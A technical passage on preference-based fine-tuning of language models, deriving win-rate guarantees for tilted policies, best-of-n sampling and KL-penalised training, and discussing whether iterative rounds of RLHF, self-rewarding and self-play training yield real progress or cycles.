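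With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the multiplier on the divergence is 39,600, so the bound guarantees improvement only for tiny steps. Schulman and colleagues' practical algorithm limits the average divergence instead, which allows larger steps but loses the strict guarantee. The difficulty disappears if a whole response counts as a single action, because no later situations follow it. Then $\gamma$ is zero, and expected reward rises by exactly the average advantage of the new policy's responses.

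Training with a KL penalty has a simpler guarantee. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the predecessor. The predecessor's divergence from itself is zero, and $\pi^*$ does at least as well as the predecessor on this objective, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] \;\ge\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

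The argument also holds for policies short of the optimum. If a policy scores at least as high as the predecessor on the penalised objective, its expected reward must exceed the predecessor's by at least $\beta$ times its divergence from the predecessor.

Neither bound involves a judge or an opponent. A guarantee about win rate must also account for which responses the new policy writes more often.

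### The covariance identity

The policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Tilting produces a new model with the same possible responses as its predecessor. It multiplies the predecessor's probability for each response by a factor that rises with the response's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

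To find the win rate of a tilted policy, fix a prompt and let $w(y)$ be the chance that response $y$ beats a random response from the predecessor, with a tie counted as half a win. The average of $w$ over the predecessor's own responses is one half, because a policy's win rate against itself is one half. Suppose the new policy multiplies each response's probability by $f(y)$ and then rescales. Its win rate is the average of $w$ over its own responses:

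$$W(\pi, \pi_0) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[f w]}{\mathbb{E}_0[f]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[f]\cdot\tfrac12 + \mathrm{Cov}_0(f, w)}{\mathbb{E}_0[f]} = \frac12 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(f, w)}{\mathbb{E}_0[f]}$$

The subscript 0 means that the averages and the covariance are over the predecessor's responses. Zhang and Ranganath prove this identity for fine-tuning on filtered data, where $f(y)$ is the chance that response $y$ passes the filter.

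The new policy therefore beats its predecessor exactly when $f$ and $w$ have a positive covariance. To see when that happens, take two independent responses $y$ and $y'$ from the predecessor and write the covariance as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_0(f,w) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_0\big[(f(y)-f(y'))\,(w(y)-w(y'))\big]$$

The tilt makes $f$ rise with the reward. The chance of winning, $w$, also rises with it if the judge always picks the higher-reward response or follows the Bradley-Terry model with that reward. When both rise with the same reward, the two differences never have opposite signs, so the covariance cannot be negative and the win rate is at least one half on every prompt. The win rate is strictly higher if the predecessor's responses vary in quality.

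The compound interest explanation in the two-prompt example shows the size of the effect. A clear answer has a reward of 3 and a 0.9 chance of beating the predecessor, a muddled answer has a reward of 2 and a 0.7 chance, and a wrong answer has a reward of 0 and a 0.3 chance.

| | Clear | Muddled | Wrong | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Tilted by $w$ | 36% | 28% | 36% | 63% |
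| Tilted by $e^{r/\beta}$, with $\beta = 1$ | 66% | 24% | 10% | 79% |

The last policy raises the average reward from 1.0 to 2.46. Its KL divergence from the predecessor is 0.65, so the penalised objective guaranteed a gain of at least 0.65, less than half the actual gain.

The guarantee applies to each prompt separately, so it also holds for any mix of prompts. An exact tilt could never produce the policy in the two-prompt example, which gained on explanations and lost on letters.

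The same reasoning applies to other opponents. If $w$ is instead the chance that a response beats some fixed rival, its average over the predecessor's responses is the predecessor's win rate against that rival. The tilted policy's win rate is that average plus the covariance. So as long as the judge follows the reward, a policy tilted by reward does at least as well as its predecessor against every rival, though it may still lose to a strong rival most of the time.

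A tilt can only change how often the policy gives responses that the predecessor already gives. If the predecessor always gives the same response, no tilt can improve it. A successor that earns more reward must then give a new response, and the identity guarantees nothing about new responses.

### Fine-tuning on preferred responses

The middle policy in the table is the target of a very simple training method. A developer draws two responses from the predecessor, asks the judge which is better, and trains the model to imitate the winner. A response enters the training data in proportion to its chance of winning, so $f = w$. The average of $w$ is one half, and the covariance of $w$ with itself is its variance, which gives Zhang and Ranganath's formula:

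$$W = \tfrac12 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}_0(w)$$

With several prompts, the variance used is the average of the variances for each prompt. In the explanation example this average is 0.064, so the win rate is 62.8%.

By this formula, the possible gain depends on how much the predecessor's responses differ in quality. If the judge likes them all equally, the variance is zero and imitating the winners achieves nothing. Zhang and Ranganath therefore suggest collecting preferences on more varied responses. Unlike the reward-based guarantee, this one also holds for a judge with circular preferences, because the method weights responses by their chance of winning rather than by reward, and a variance is never negative.

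Zhang and Ranganath prove that the win rate stays below 100% whenever the predecessor can write at least three different responses. In fact, it can never exceed two thirds. Suppose we draw three responses from the predecessor, compare each pair, and choose one of the three at random as the opponent. The fine-tuned policy's response corresponds to the winner of the other two, so it beats the opponent only if it has beaten both of the other responses. At most one of the three can do that, and a third of the time that response is the opponent, so the policy wins at most two thirds of the time. A win rate well above 67% after one round of this method suggests an error, or an effect of training other than imitating the target.

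A stricter filter can raise the win rate further. If a judge ranks responses without ties and the developer keeps only those in the predecessor's top tenth, a kept response beats 95% of the predecessor's responses on average, but the developer discards nine responses in ten.

### Best-of-n in numbers

Best-of-n is also a tilt of the predecessor. Suppose the judge goes by the score used to pick the best draw, and there are no ties. Let $u$ be the share of the predecessor's responses that a given response beats. Over the predecessor's responses, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a response to be the best of n, the other $n-1$ draws must all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{n-1}$. After rescaling, the tilt is

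$$f(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

Gui and colleagues derive both the win rate and the KL divergence from this factor:

$$W = \int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain the win rate more directly. Comparing best-of-n with the predecessor takes $n + 1$ draws from the predecessor, and best-of-n gets $n$ of them. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability $n/(n+1)$.

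Gui and colleagues also find the policy with the highest possible win rate for a given divergence. It tilts by $e^{cu}$, where a larger $c$ allows a larger divergence. This is the policy that KL-penalised training would aim for if each response's reward were the share of the predecessor's responses it beats. The last column of the table applies their formula:

| Draws (n) | Win rate | KL divergence | Highest win rate at that divergence |
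|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 80.4% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 89.0% |

The gap is widest when n is 2, and even then it is less than one percentage point. Best-of-n is therefore close to the best possible trade-off between winning and staying near the predecessor, but it requires generating n responses for each one it returns.

The win rate depends on the shape of the tilt as well as its strength. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a method that keeps drawing responses until one passes a fixed threshold. If one response in eight passes, this method needs eight draws on average, as many as best-of-8, but has a higher win rate of 93.8%, so it makes better use of computing time. However, its KL divergence is 2.08 instead of 1.20, and best-of-n would win about 95% of the time at that divergence.

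The best-of-n formulas for win rate and divergence fit open-ended writing better than short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues prove that both formulas are upper bounds, which are close only when the predecessor rarely repeats itself. In their simplest example, the predecessor has one good response and one bad response, and gives them equally often. The best that best-of-n can do is always give the good response, which ties with the predecessor half the time. As the number of draws grows, its win rate therefore approaches 75% instead of 100%, and its divergence approaches $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ instead of growing without limit. They find a similar pattern with a real model on prompts such as one asking for the capital of France, where the usual formula overstates the divergence considerably after about 20 draws.

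Ties in quality lower the win rate even when the responses all differ. On mathematics problems that the predecessor gets right 60% of the time, best-of-8 with a perfect checker would be right 99.9% of the time. By the accuracy formula, its win rate would be 70%, compared with 89% in the table.

### When the reward model only has to rank

So far, the reward used for tilting has been the same one the judge follows. A reward model only estimates that reward, and its scores may be on a completely different scale. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the basic guarantee still holds if the reward model is rank-preserving, meaning that whenever one response has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher score. If the predecessor can write every response and the responses don't all have the same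 true reward, the exact optimum of KL-penalised training on such a reward model has a higher expected true reward than the predecessor.

Their argument for methods such as DPO uses a covariance too. With $r^*$ for the true reward, the gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_0\!\left(r^*,\ \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)$$

The ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ is the rescaled tilt factor, so this is the covariance identity with true reward in place of $w$. Nishimori and colleagues define improvement as a gain in expected reward, but the same condition also guarantees a win rate of at least one half if the judge follows the true reward.

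A perfect ranking and an exact tilt guarantee more than a win rate above one half. If we replace $w$ with a quantity that is 1 for responses above any chosen quality threshold and 0 for the rest, this quantity also rises with true reward. The covariance therefore again cannot be negative, and the new policy passes the threshold at least as often as its predecessor. Because this holds for every threshold, excellent responses become more common, very bad ones become rarer, and average reward rises whether the developer squares the rewards, takes their square roots or leaves them unchanged. Supporters of win rate and supporters of expected reward would then agree that the new policy is better, though not on how much better.

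The condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every pair of responses, including those the predecessor almost never writes. In the earlier example of rare disasters, a reward model that misordered only 0.2% of pairs lowered the win rate of best-of-1,000 sampling to 37%.

Nishimori and colleagues treat each comparison as a yes-or-no classification problem and prove that a broad class of training losses, including the usual one for reward models, produces a rank-preserving reward model. The proof assumes that there is unlimited data on every pair of responses and that most judgements favour the better response. Random labelling errors need not change the order. If judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and a careless annotator reverses 40% of the labels at random, A still wins 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% of the recorded comparisons. Nishimori and colleagues also prove that such errors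 leave the best reward model unchanged if the loss has a certain symmetry.

Even a simple ranking is hard to learn from limited data. In one experiment, a small network learned to score images of handwritten digits from 10,000 comparisons in which the larger digit usually won. Although there were only ten levels of quality, the network identified the larger digit in just 92.2% of test pairs with the most accurate of five training losses, before the researchers added any labelling errors.

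They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. When they reversed 40% of the labels, the win rate fell from 84.5% to 79.6% for ordinary DPO and from 85.8% to 82.1% for a version with a symmetric loss. These win rates are against a fixed reference answer to each prompt, not the predecessor, so they measure how well each method tolerates label errors but not how much either improved on its starting point.

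### What win rate shows about the best policy

The results above run from reward to win rate. In the other direction, a win rate reveals rather little about how close a policy is to the best one available. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, study this question because a developer who collects data for another round of training wants the data to include the kinds of response that the best policy would write. They measure this by the coverage coefficient,

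$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts, where $\pi^*$ is the optimum of the penalised objective. The coefficient is 1 if the two policies are identical, and very large if $\pi$ hardly ever writes responses that $\pi^*$ writes often.

Their lemma compares $\pi$ with a second policy. Let $p$ be the win rate of $\pi$ over that policy, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the second policy falls short of $\pi^*$ on the penalised objective. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for any positive number $a$,

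$$C \;\ge\; \left(\sqrt{(a + 2p)\,\log\frac{1+a}{a}} + \sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{2\beta}}\right)^{-1}$$

A policy that rarely beats a near-optimal opponent must therefore have poor coverage. But the bound is weak. Even against the optimal policy, where $\Delta = 0$, a win rate of 5% implies only that $C$ is at least about 1.5, and a win rate of 1% implies only that it is at least 2.7. At a win rate of 25% or above, the bound never exceeds 1, and $C$ is at least 1 for every policy. The lemma can therefore help identify a policy that lags far behind its opponent, but it provides no information about the coverage of a policy that wins more than half the time.

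Huang, Li and colleagues prove that coverage approaches 1 as a policy's score on the penalised objective approaches the optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, however, the constant in their bound is about 485 million, so the bound is informative only for policies extremely close to the optimum. Their practical algorithm uses win rates instead, because estimating a win rate takes much less computation than estimating the penalised objective. At each step, the algorithm collects data from whichever available policy has the highest estimated win rate over the policy being trained.

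### Why a trained network can miss the guarantee

The covariance identity still applies to a trained network, with $f$ equal to the actual ratio $\pi/\pi_0$, as long as the network writes only responses that its predecessor could write. But training cannot ensure that this ratio rises with reward. An exact tilt adjusts the probability of each response to each prompt independently. A network makes all these adjustments with one set of parameters, so a change that improves its explanations may also alter its letters. In the two-prompt example, the lopsided policy is 0.2 times as likely as its predecessor to write a warm letter and 1.8 times as likely to write a stiff one. On that prompt the ratio falls as reward rises, so the covariance is −0.2 and the win rate is 30%.

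Gui and colleagues provide real examples of networks that missed their targets. They tried to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to imitate its own best-of-8 responses, which would give a win rate of about 89% if the imitation were perfect. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses improved the model only marginally. Methods that learn from the contrast between the best and worst responses did much better, but they can lower the probabilities of both, as in the earlier DPO example. In these experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Some models matched the win rate of Gui and colleagues' own method, but their average response was nearly twice as long as before training, and estimates of the KL divergence did not reflect this change. Gui and colleagues' method came closest to true best-of-8. It combines imitation with contrast, which keeps the probability of the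 best responses high.

The guarantee also requires the judge to follow the reward used in training. If a different judge evaluates the result, $f$ rises with one measure of quality and $w$ with another, and their covariance can have either sign. A developer can check for this before training. When $\beta$ is large, the tilt is slight, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the identity becomes

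$$W \approx \tfrac12 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(r, w)}{\beta}$$

The developer can sample responses from the predecessor, score them with the reward model and have the judge compare them. If responses with higher scores tend to win, a slight tilt toward higher reward should raise the win rate. A strong tilt may not, because its effect depends almost entirely on the few responses with the highest scores.

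### Nineteen losses in 72 training runs

Zhang and Ranganath designed an experiment that removes most of these complications. They started from Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, and two public collections of comparisons, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. For each collection, they created the predecessor by fine-tuning the model on all the responses, good and bad, and trained a second copy as the judge. The judge agreed with the original human labels only 69% of the time, but this did not matter because they replaced those labels with the judge's own choices. They also used the same judge to evaluate the final models, so its preferences were correct by definition.

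They then trained the predecessor with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in 72 settings, one for each combination of the two collections, three objectives (the ordinary win rate, its logarithmic version and its logit version), four strengths of KL penalty and three sources of preference. The sources were a reward model, an imperfect judge and the oracle, which is the judge used for evaluation.

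By a count of the published results, 53 of the 72 trained models had win rates above 50% against their predecessor, and 19 were below 50%. The win rates ranged from 33.8% to 70.5%. Nine of the 19 losing models came from the 24 settings that used the oracle, so a mismatch between the reward and the judge can't explain those nine losses.

Sampling error accounts for some of the losses, but probably not all. Zhang and Ranganath tested every model on the same 100 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to five points. Several losing models had win rates within a few points of 50%, but four were below 40%, more than two standard errors away. The 19 losses are not independent evidence, because they share prompts and starting models.

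The covariance guarantee applies most directly to the eight settings that combined the oracle with the ordinary win rate as the objective. In these settings, the ideal tilt rises with $w$ itself, so an exact optimum would win at least half the time on every prompt. Seven of the eight trained models won between 52% and 68% of the time, and the other won 45%. Most therefore improved on the predecessor, but by much less than the optimum would. With the weakest penalty, the optimal policy would almost always write whichever of the predecessor's possible responses is most likely to win, but the two models trained with that penalty won only 65% and 52% of the time.

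Only 2 of the 24 models trained on the ordinary win rate lost to their predecessor, compared with 17 of the 48 trained on the logarithmic and logit versions. Both versions give extreme values to near-certain preferences, which might make training less stable. But Zhang and Ranganath found no reliable difference among the three objectives when they tested the full range of results, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

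The clearest sign that training fell short of its target is that two objectives with the same optimum produced different win rates. Standard RLHF maximises the reward of the new policy's response. Zhang and Ranganath also tried maximising the difference between that reward and the reward of a response from the predecessor. The new policy has no influence over the predecessor's reward, so subtracting it cannot change which policy is best, but it does add random variation to the training signal. On the Helpful and Harmless data with the weakest penalty, the standard version reached a win rate of 70.5% and the other version only 51.8%. On the OpenAssistant data with a stronger penalty, however, the version with the subtraction did better, at 73.1% against 66.7%.

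Zhang and Ranganath's comparison of training methods supports the same conclusion. They calculated the win rate each method would achieve if it reached its target, then compared it with the measured win rate. Fine-tuning on preferred responses did about as well as predicted, and so did DPO with a strong penalty. RLHF fell well short, even though its predicted win rate was much higher than fine-tuning's. Replacing RLHF's reward model with the oracle made its result worse.

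The best predictor of a model's win rate was how far training had reduced its loss. Across the 72 settings, a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Win rate had no statistically significant relationship with the source of preferences, the strength of the penalty or the choice of objective.

These results come from one small model trained with largely default PPO settings, so the share of losing models may be quite different for other models or settings. They do show that a correct objective and a correct judge are not enough to guarantee a win, because the guarantee holds only for an optimum that training may not reach. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend running the same training several times with different random seeds, so that a developer can measure each resulting model against the predecessor.

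## Whether beating each predecessor adds up to progress

When a developer trains a model in rounds and each version beats its predecessor, the latest version is far better than the original if every round shifts the policy towards higher values of the same reward. It may not be if rounds trade one strength for another, even when the judge's verdicts never contradict each other.

### When the wins add up

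Suppose every round applies an exact tilt by the same reward $r$, with the KL penalty measured from the previous version. Each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so after $t$ rounds

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Version $t$ is therefore a tilt of any earlier version $s$ by the factor $e^{(t-s)r/\beta}$, which rises with reward. If the judge follows the reward, the covariance identity implies that version $t$ wins at least half the time against every earlier version. Three such rounds produce the same policy as one round with a third of the penalty. If the developer instead keeps the original model as the reference throughout, later rounds have the same optimum as the first, so they change nothing.

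In the compound interest example with $\beta = 1$, the versions from three successive rounds beat their immediate predecessors 79%, 61% and 54% of the time. The average reward rises from 1.0 to 2.46, 2.86 and 2.95, out of 3. The win rate falls as the gains shrink, because later versions almost always give the clear answer and so tie with each other.

When responses rarely tie, the win rate can stay constant while the gains shrink. Suppose each version learns to imitate perfectly the better of two responses from its predecessor. The versions are then equivalent to best-of-2, best-of-4 and best-of-8 sampling from the original model. Best-of-n beats a single draw with probability $n/(n+1)$, and the same argument gives its win rate over best-of-m:

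$$P(\text{best-of-}n \text{ beats best-of-}m) = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

Doubling n therefore wins two thirds of comparisons every time. What this does to the average reward depends on how rewards are spread:

| Draws (n) | Win rate over previous version | Win rate over original | Average reward, uniform from 0 to 1 | Average reward, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 50% | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.667 | 1.50 |
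| 4 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 0.800 | 2.08 |
| 8 | 66.7% | 88.9% | 0.889 | 2.72 |
| 16 | 66.7% | 94.1% | 0.941 | 3.38 |

When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gains shrink from 0.167 to 0.133, 0.089 and 0.052. In the last column, rewards follow an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit and a long tail of rare, excellent responses, and the gains grow from 0.50 to 0.66. A developer who sees only a steady 67% win rate cannot tell whether the gains are shrinking or growing.

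Best-of-n beats best-of-m with odds of n to m, so the odds from successive rounds multiply here. Three rounds won at 2 to 1 give odds of 8 to 1 over the original, a win rate of 88.9%. The Elo system is built on the same rule, and each doubling of the odds adds 120 points. If every round were won at 2 to 1, the rating would rise by 120 points per round without limit, even if rewards could never exceed 1.

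### Thirty wins and a lower average

Suppose three policies answer the same prompt. Each draws from three equally likely responses, and the judge always picks the response with the higher reward.

| Policy | Rewards | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | Beats C 5/9 of the time |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | Beats A 5/9 of the time |
| C | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | Beats B 5/9 of the time |

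B beats A in five of the nine equally likely pairs, because its 6 beats A's 3 and 5, and its 8 beats A's 3, 5 and 7. C beats B in five pairs, because its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1, and its 9 beats all three of B's numbers. A beats C in five pairs, because its 3 beats C's 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat C's 2 and 4.

A developer who moves from A to B, then to C, then back to A sees a win rate of 56% at every step but ends with the model they started with. The model can even get worse. Suppose that when A returns, each of its rewards is 0.1 lower, at 2.9, 4.9 and 6.9. It still beats C 5/9 of the time, because the reduction is too small to change the order of any pair. If B and C return with the same reduction, and every further cycle subtracts another 0.1, each version beats its predecessor while the average reward slowly falls.

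After 30 updates, the policy earns a reward of 2, 4 or 6. Its average reward has fallen from 5 to 4, and it beats the original policy only a third of the time. Multiplying the odds of each update beating its predecessor, as an Elo rating would, predicts a 99.9% win rate against the original.

Each response in this example has a single numerical score, and the judge ranks all of them consistently. The cycle comes from comparing responses drawn at random from each policy, so a more consistent judge would not remove it. The cycle also persists when the judge accounts for the size of the score differences. Under a Bradley-Terry judge using these scores, B beats A 53% of the time, C beats B 50.3% and A beats C 53%.

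Exact tilts by one reward avoid such cycles because they make each new version at least as likely as the one before to pass any given quality threshold. If this holds at every step, it also holds between the first version and the last. It doesn't hold between A and B, because although B is more likely than A to score at least 6, B scores below 3 a third of the time and A never does.

Win rates within a cycle can be much higher when a test covers several prompts. Suppose a policy's scores on ten prompts are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Each round of training raises nine of the scores by one point but drops the highest from 9 to 0. Every version then has a 90% win rate against its predecessor, but the average score stays at 4.5, and the tenth update restores the original policy.

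With a consistent judge, the win rates in a cycle of ten versions can average at most 90%. A score cannot rise at all ten steps and finish where it started, so at least one comparison in ten must be a loss or the equivalent in ties. For a cycle of three, the maximum average is two thirds. A run can therefore pass the handbook's 65% threshold for a strong improvement in every round and still return to its starting point.

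### Self-play can go in circles

Some training methods set out to beat the current version of the policy rather than to raise a fixed reward. In the self-play method of Wu and colleagues, each round starts by estimating $w_t(y)$, the chance that response $y$ beats a random response from the current policy $\pi_t$. The ideal update then makes likely winners more common:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, w_t(y)}$$

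$\eta$ sets the step size. As with fine-tuning on preferred responses, the tilt factor rises with a response's chance of winning, so the new policy beats the old one at least half the time, even if the judge has circular preferences. If the judge follows a single reward, $w_t$ rises with that reward in every round, so each round shifts the policy towards higher-reward responses and the wins add up. With circular preferences, the chance of winning depends on the current policy, so a response favoured in one round can be likely to lose in the next.

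Rock-paper-scissors shows what can happen. The policy below starts by playing rock half the time and makes eight exact updates with $\eta = 4$:

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Win rate over previous version | Win rate over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | – | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 65% | 10% | 57% | 57% |
| 4 | 2% | 43% | 55% | 65% | 48% |
| 6 | 7% | 2% | 92% | 56% | 39% |
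| 8 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 72% | 47% |

The policy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. All eight versions beat their immediate predecessors, but the last one loses to the original. The last version is also easier to exploit, since a rival that always plays paper would hold it to a 22% win rate, compared with 37.5% for the original.

In this game, every update moves the policy further from the even mixture $u$, which is the von Neumann winner. The KL divergence of $u$ from the policy changes by

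$$\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, \pi_t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[e^{\eta w_t}\big] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_u[w_t]$$

The even mixture wins half the time against everything, so the last term is $\eta/2$. The current policy also wins half the time against itself, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the first term is at least $\eta/2$. The distance therefore never shrinks, and it grows whenever some moves do better than others against the current policy.

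Yet the average of all the versions approaches a von Neumann winner. Wu and colleagues prove that after $T$ exact updates, with $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the average policy's worst win rate falls short of one half by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. A system would play the average policy by picking one of the saved versions at random for each response. In the example, averaging all nine versions gives 28% rock, 29% paper and 44% scissors, and that mixture has a win rate of at least 42% against any rival.

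Developers normally release the final model, which this theorem does not cover. The guarantee also improves slowly. Halving the possible shortfall takes four times as many rounds, and Wu and colleagues ran three in their experiments. Adding a KL penalty can help. The Nash learning method of Munos and colleagues includes one and has a guarantee for its final model, provided training can set the probability of every response separately.

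### Local wins and global wins

This problem was familiar from game-playing programs before it arose with language models. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play relies on the assumption that if each new version beats the last, it also beats all the earlier ones. Training against the latest version is still useful, because a policy soon has little left to learn from a fixed, weak opponent.

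They prove that any such game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let $\phi(\pi,\pi')$ measure how far $\pi$ beats $\pi'$, for example as the logarithm of the odds of winning. Then

$$\phi(\pi, \pi') = f(\pi) - f(\pi') + c(\pi, \pi')$$

Here $f$ is a policy's rating, its average result over the whole pool, and the remainder $c$ averages to zero for every policy. The best-of-n family is entirely transitive, with $f = \log n$ up to a constant. The policies A, B and C are entirely cyclic, because each one's win over one rival cancels its loss to the other. Most games contain both parts, and a win over the predecessor is progress only to the extent that it comes from $f$.

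Balduzzi and colleagues tested training methods on games in which players divide limited resources among several contests. Cycles are common in these games, and plain self-play did much worse than methods that trained each new player against a mixture of earlier ones.

### Two rounds of self-rewarding training

How much this matters for language models depends on how large the cyclic part is in practice. In an early experiment with favourable results, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and examples of how to grade answers. This first model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them on a five-point scale. The highest-graded and lowest-graded answers became the preferred and rejected responses for DPO, which produced the second model. Repeating the process with the second model produced the third.

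GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 256 test prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. Conflicting verdicts counted as ties. The baseline was the same Llama model fine-tuned on the human-written answers alone, and it performed almost identically to the first model.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model against first | 55.5% | 11.7% | 72% |
| Third model against second | 47.7% | 12.5% | 68% |
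| Second model against baseline | 49.2% | 14.5% | 67% |
| Third model against baseline | 62.5% | 9.8% | 76% |

The last two rows matter most because successive win rates of 72% and 68% do not establish progress by themselves. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, the first model could still beat the third up to 60% of the time. The direct comparison with the baseline makes that very unlikely. The third model beats the baseline more often than the second did, so its advantage over the second also holds against an older opponent.

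The third model beat the baseline somewhat less often than a simple rating system would predict. Multiplying the odds of the second model beating the baseline by the odds of the third beating the second gives an expected win rate of 81%, but the measured rate was 76%. With 256 prompts, this gap could easily be due to chance.

The models also improved against an outside opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, with win rates of 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% on AlpacaEval. If Elo ratings described these models well, that rise would imply head-to-head win rates of about 62% and 59%, lower than the measured 72% and 68%. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that head-to-head wins overstated the gain against a strong opponent. The average answer also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Yuan and colleagues found no improvement in mathematics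 or logical reasoning, and they expect further rounds to eventually stop helping.

### Gains that disappear by the third round

Other experiments from the same year reached that limit. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes DICE, a method in which a model trained with DPO supplies its own reward. The reward for a response is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ minus a penalty for length. The first term is high when training has made the response more likely. The model generates 16 answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair for the next round of DPO.

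Wu and colleagues trained a Mistral model for three rounds with each of three methods. These were DPO, their self-play method, and IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between preferred and rejected responses. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, adjusted to offset the judge's taste for long answers:

| Method and starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
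|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, Zephyr 7B | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| DICE, Llama 3 8B | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| DPO, Mistral 7B | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| IPO, Mistral 7B | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| Self-play, Mistral 7B | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |

Each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. DPO's small decline could be chance, but DICE's drops of about seven points are too large for that. In the third round, DICE lost most of what it had gained in the first two. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed.

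Reusing the same answers as well can be worse. After one round of continued DPO on a fixed set of recorded comparisons, the Zephyr model scored 13.4%, and after two it scored 5.0%, far below its starting point. As in the earlier DPO example, a fixed dataset may not contain the mistakes the model has started to make.

The Mistral runs show that a model can keep beating its predecessors without improving on other tests. Under all three methods, each new version beat the previous ones according to PairRM, the small model that judged pairs of answers in training. Yet IPO's AlpacaEval score fell after the first round, while its average answer grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. DPO's third version beat its second according to PairRM, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 40.0% to 32.3%.

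Self-play avoided the decline on AlpacaEval but may not have on harder prompts. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, examined Wu and colleagues' self-play models based on Llama 3. The models' AlpacaEval score rose each round, from 31.7% to 35.2% and then 38.8%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, their score fell from 31.0% to 30.1% and then 29.8%. The whole drop is smaller than the standard error of about two points on each score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues call it a severe collapse, but it is safer to conclude that two more rounds of training brought no measurable gain on the harder prompts.

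Their explanation is that PairRM is overconfident. It often rates one answer as almost certain to beat another that means nearly the same thing, and the update then treats noise as a strong preference. To correct this, they moved the estimated chance of winning towards one half when two answers were similar in meaning, and trained the model to keep its internal representations of the two answers apart. With both changes, the Arena-Hard score rose from 30.0% to 31.5% over three rounds, which is also within the margin of error. The final AlpacaEval score was 41.0% with the changes, compared with 38.8% without them.

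### How often judges contradict themselves

A judge with circular preferences would make cycles between policies more likely. Xu and colleagues measured how often model judges have such preferences. For sets of three models, they had the judge compare each pair of answers to the same instruction, then counted the instructions on which the three verdicts contradicted each other.

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the verdicts were circular on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on the models. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, they were circular on 20.9% to 22.9%, which is not much below chance. Tossing a fair coin for each pair would give 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular.

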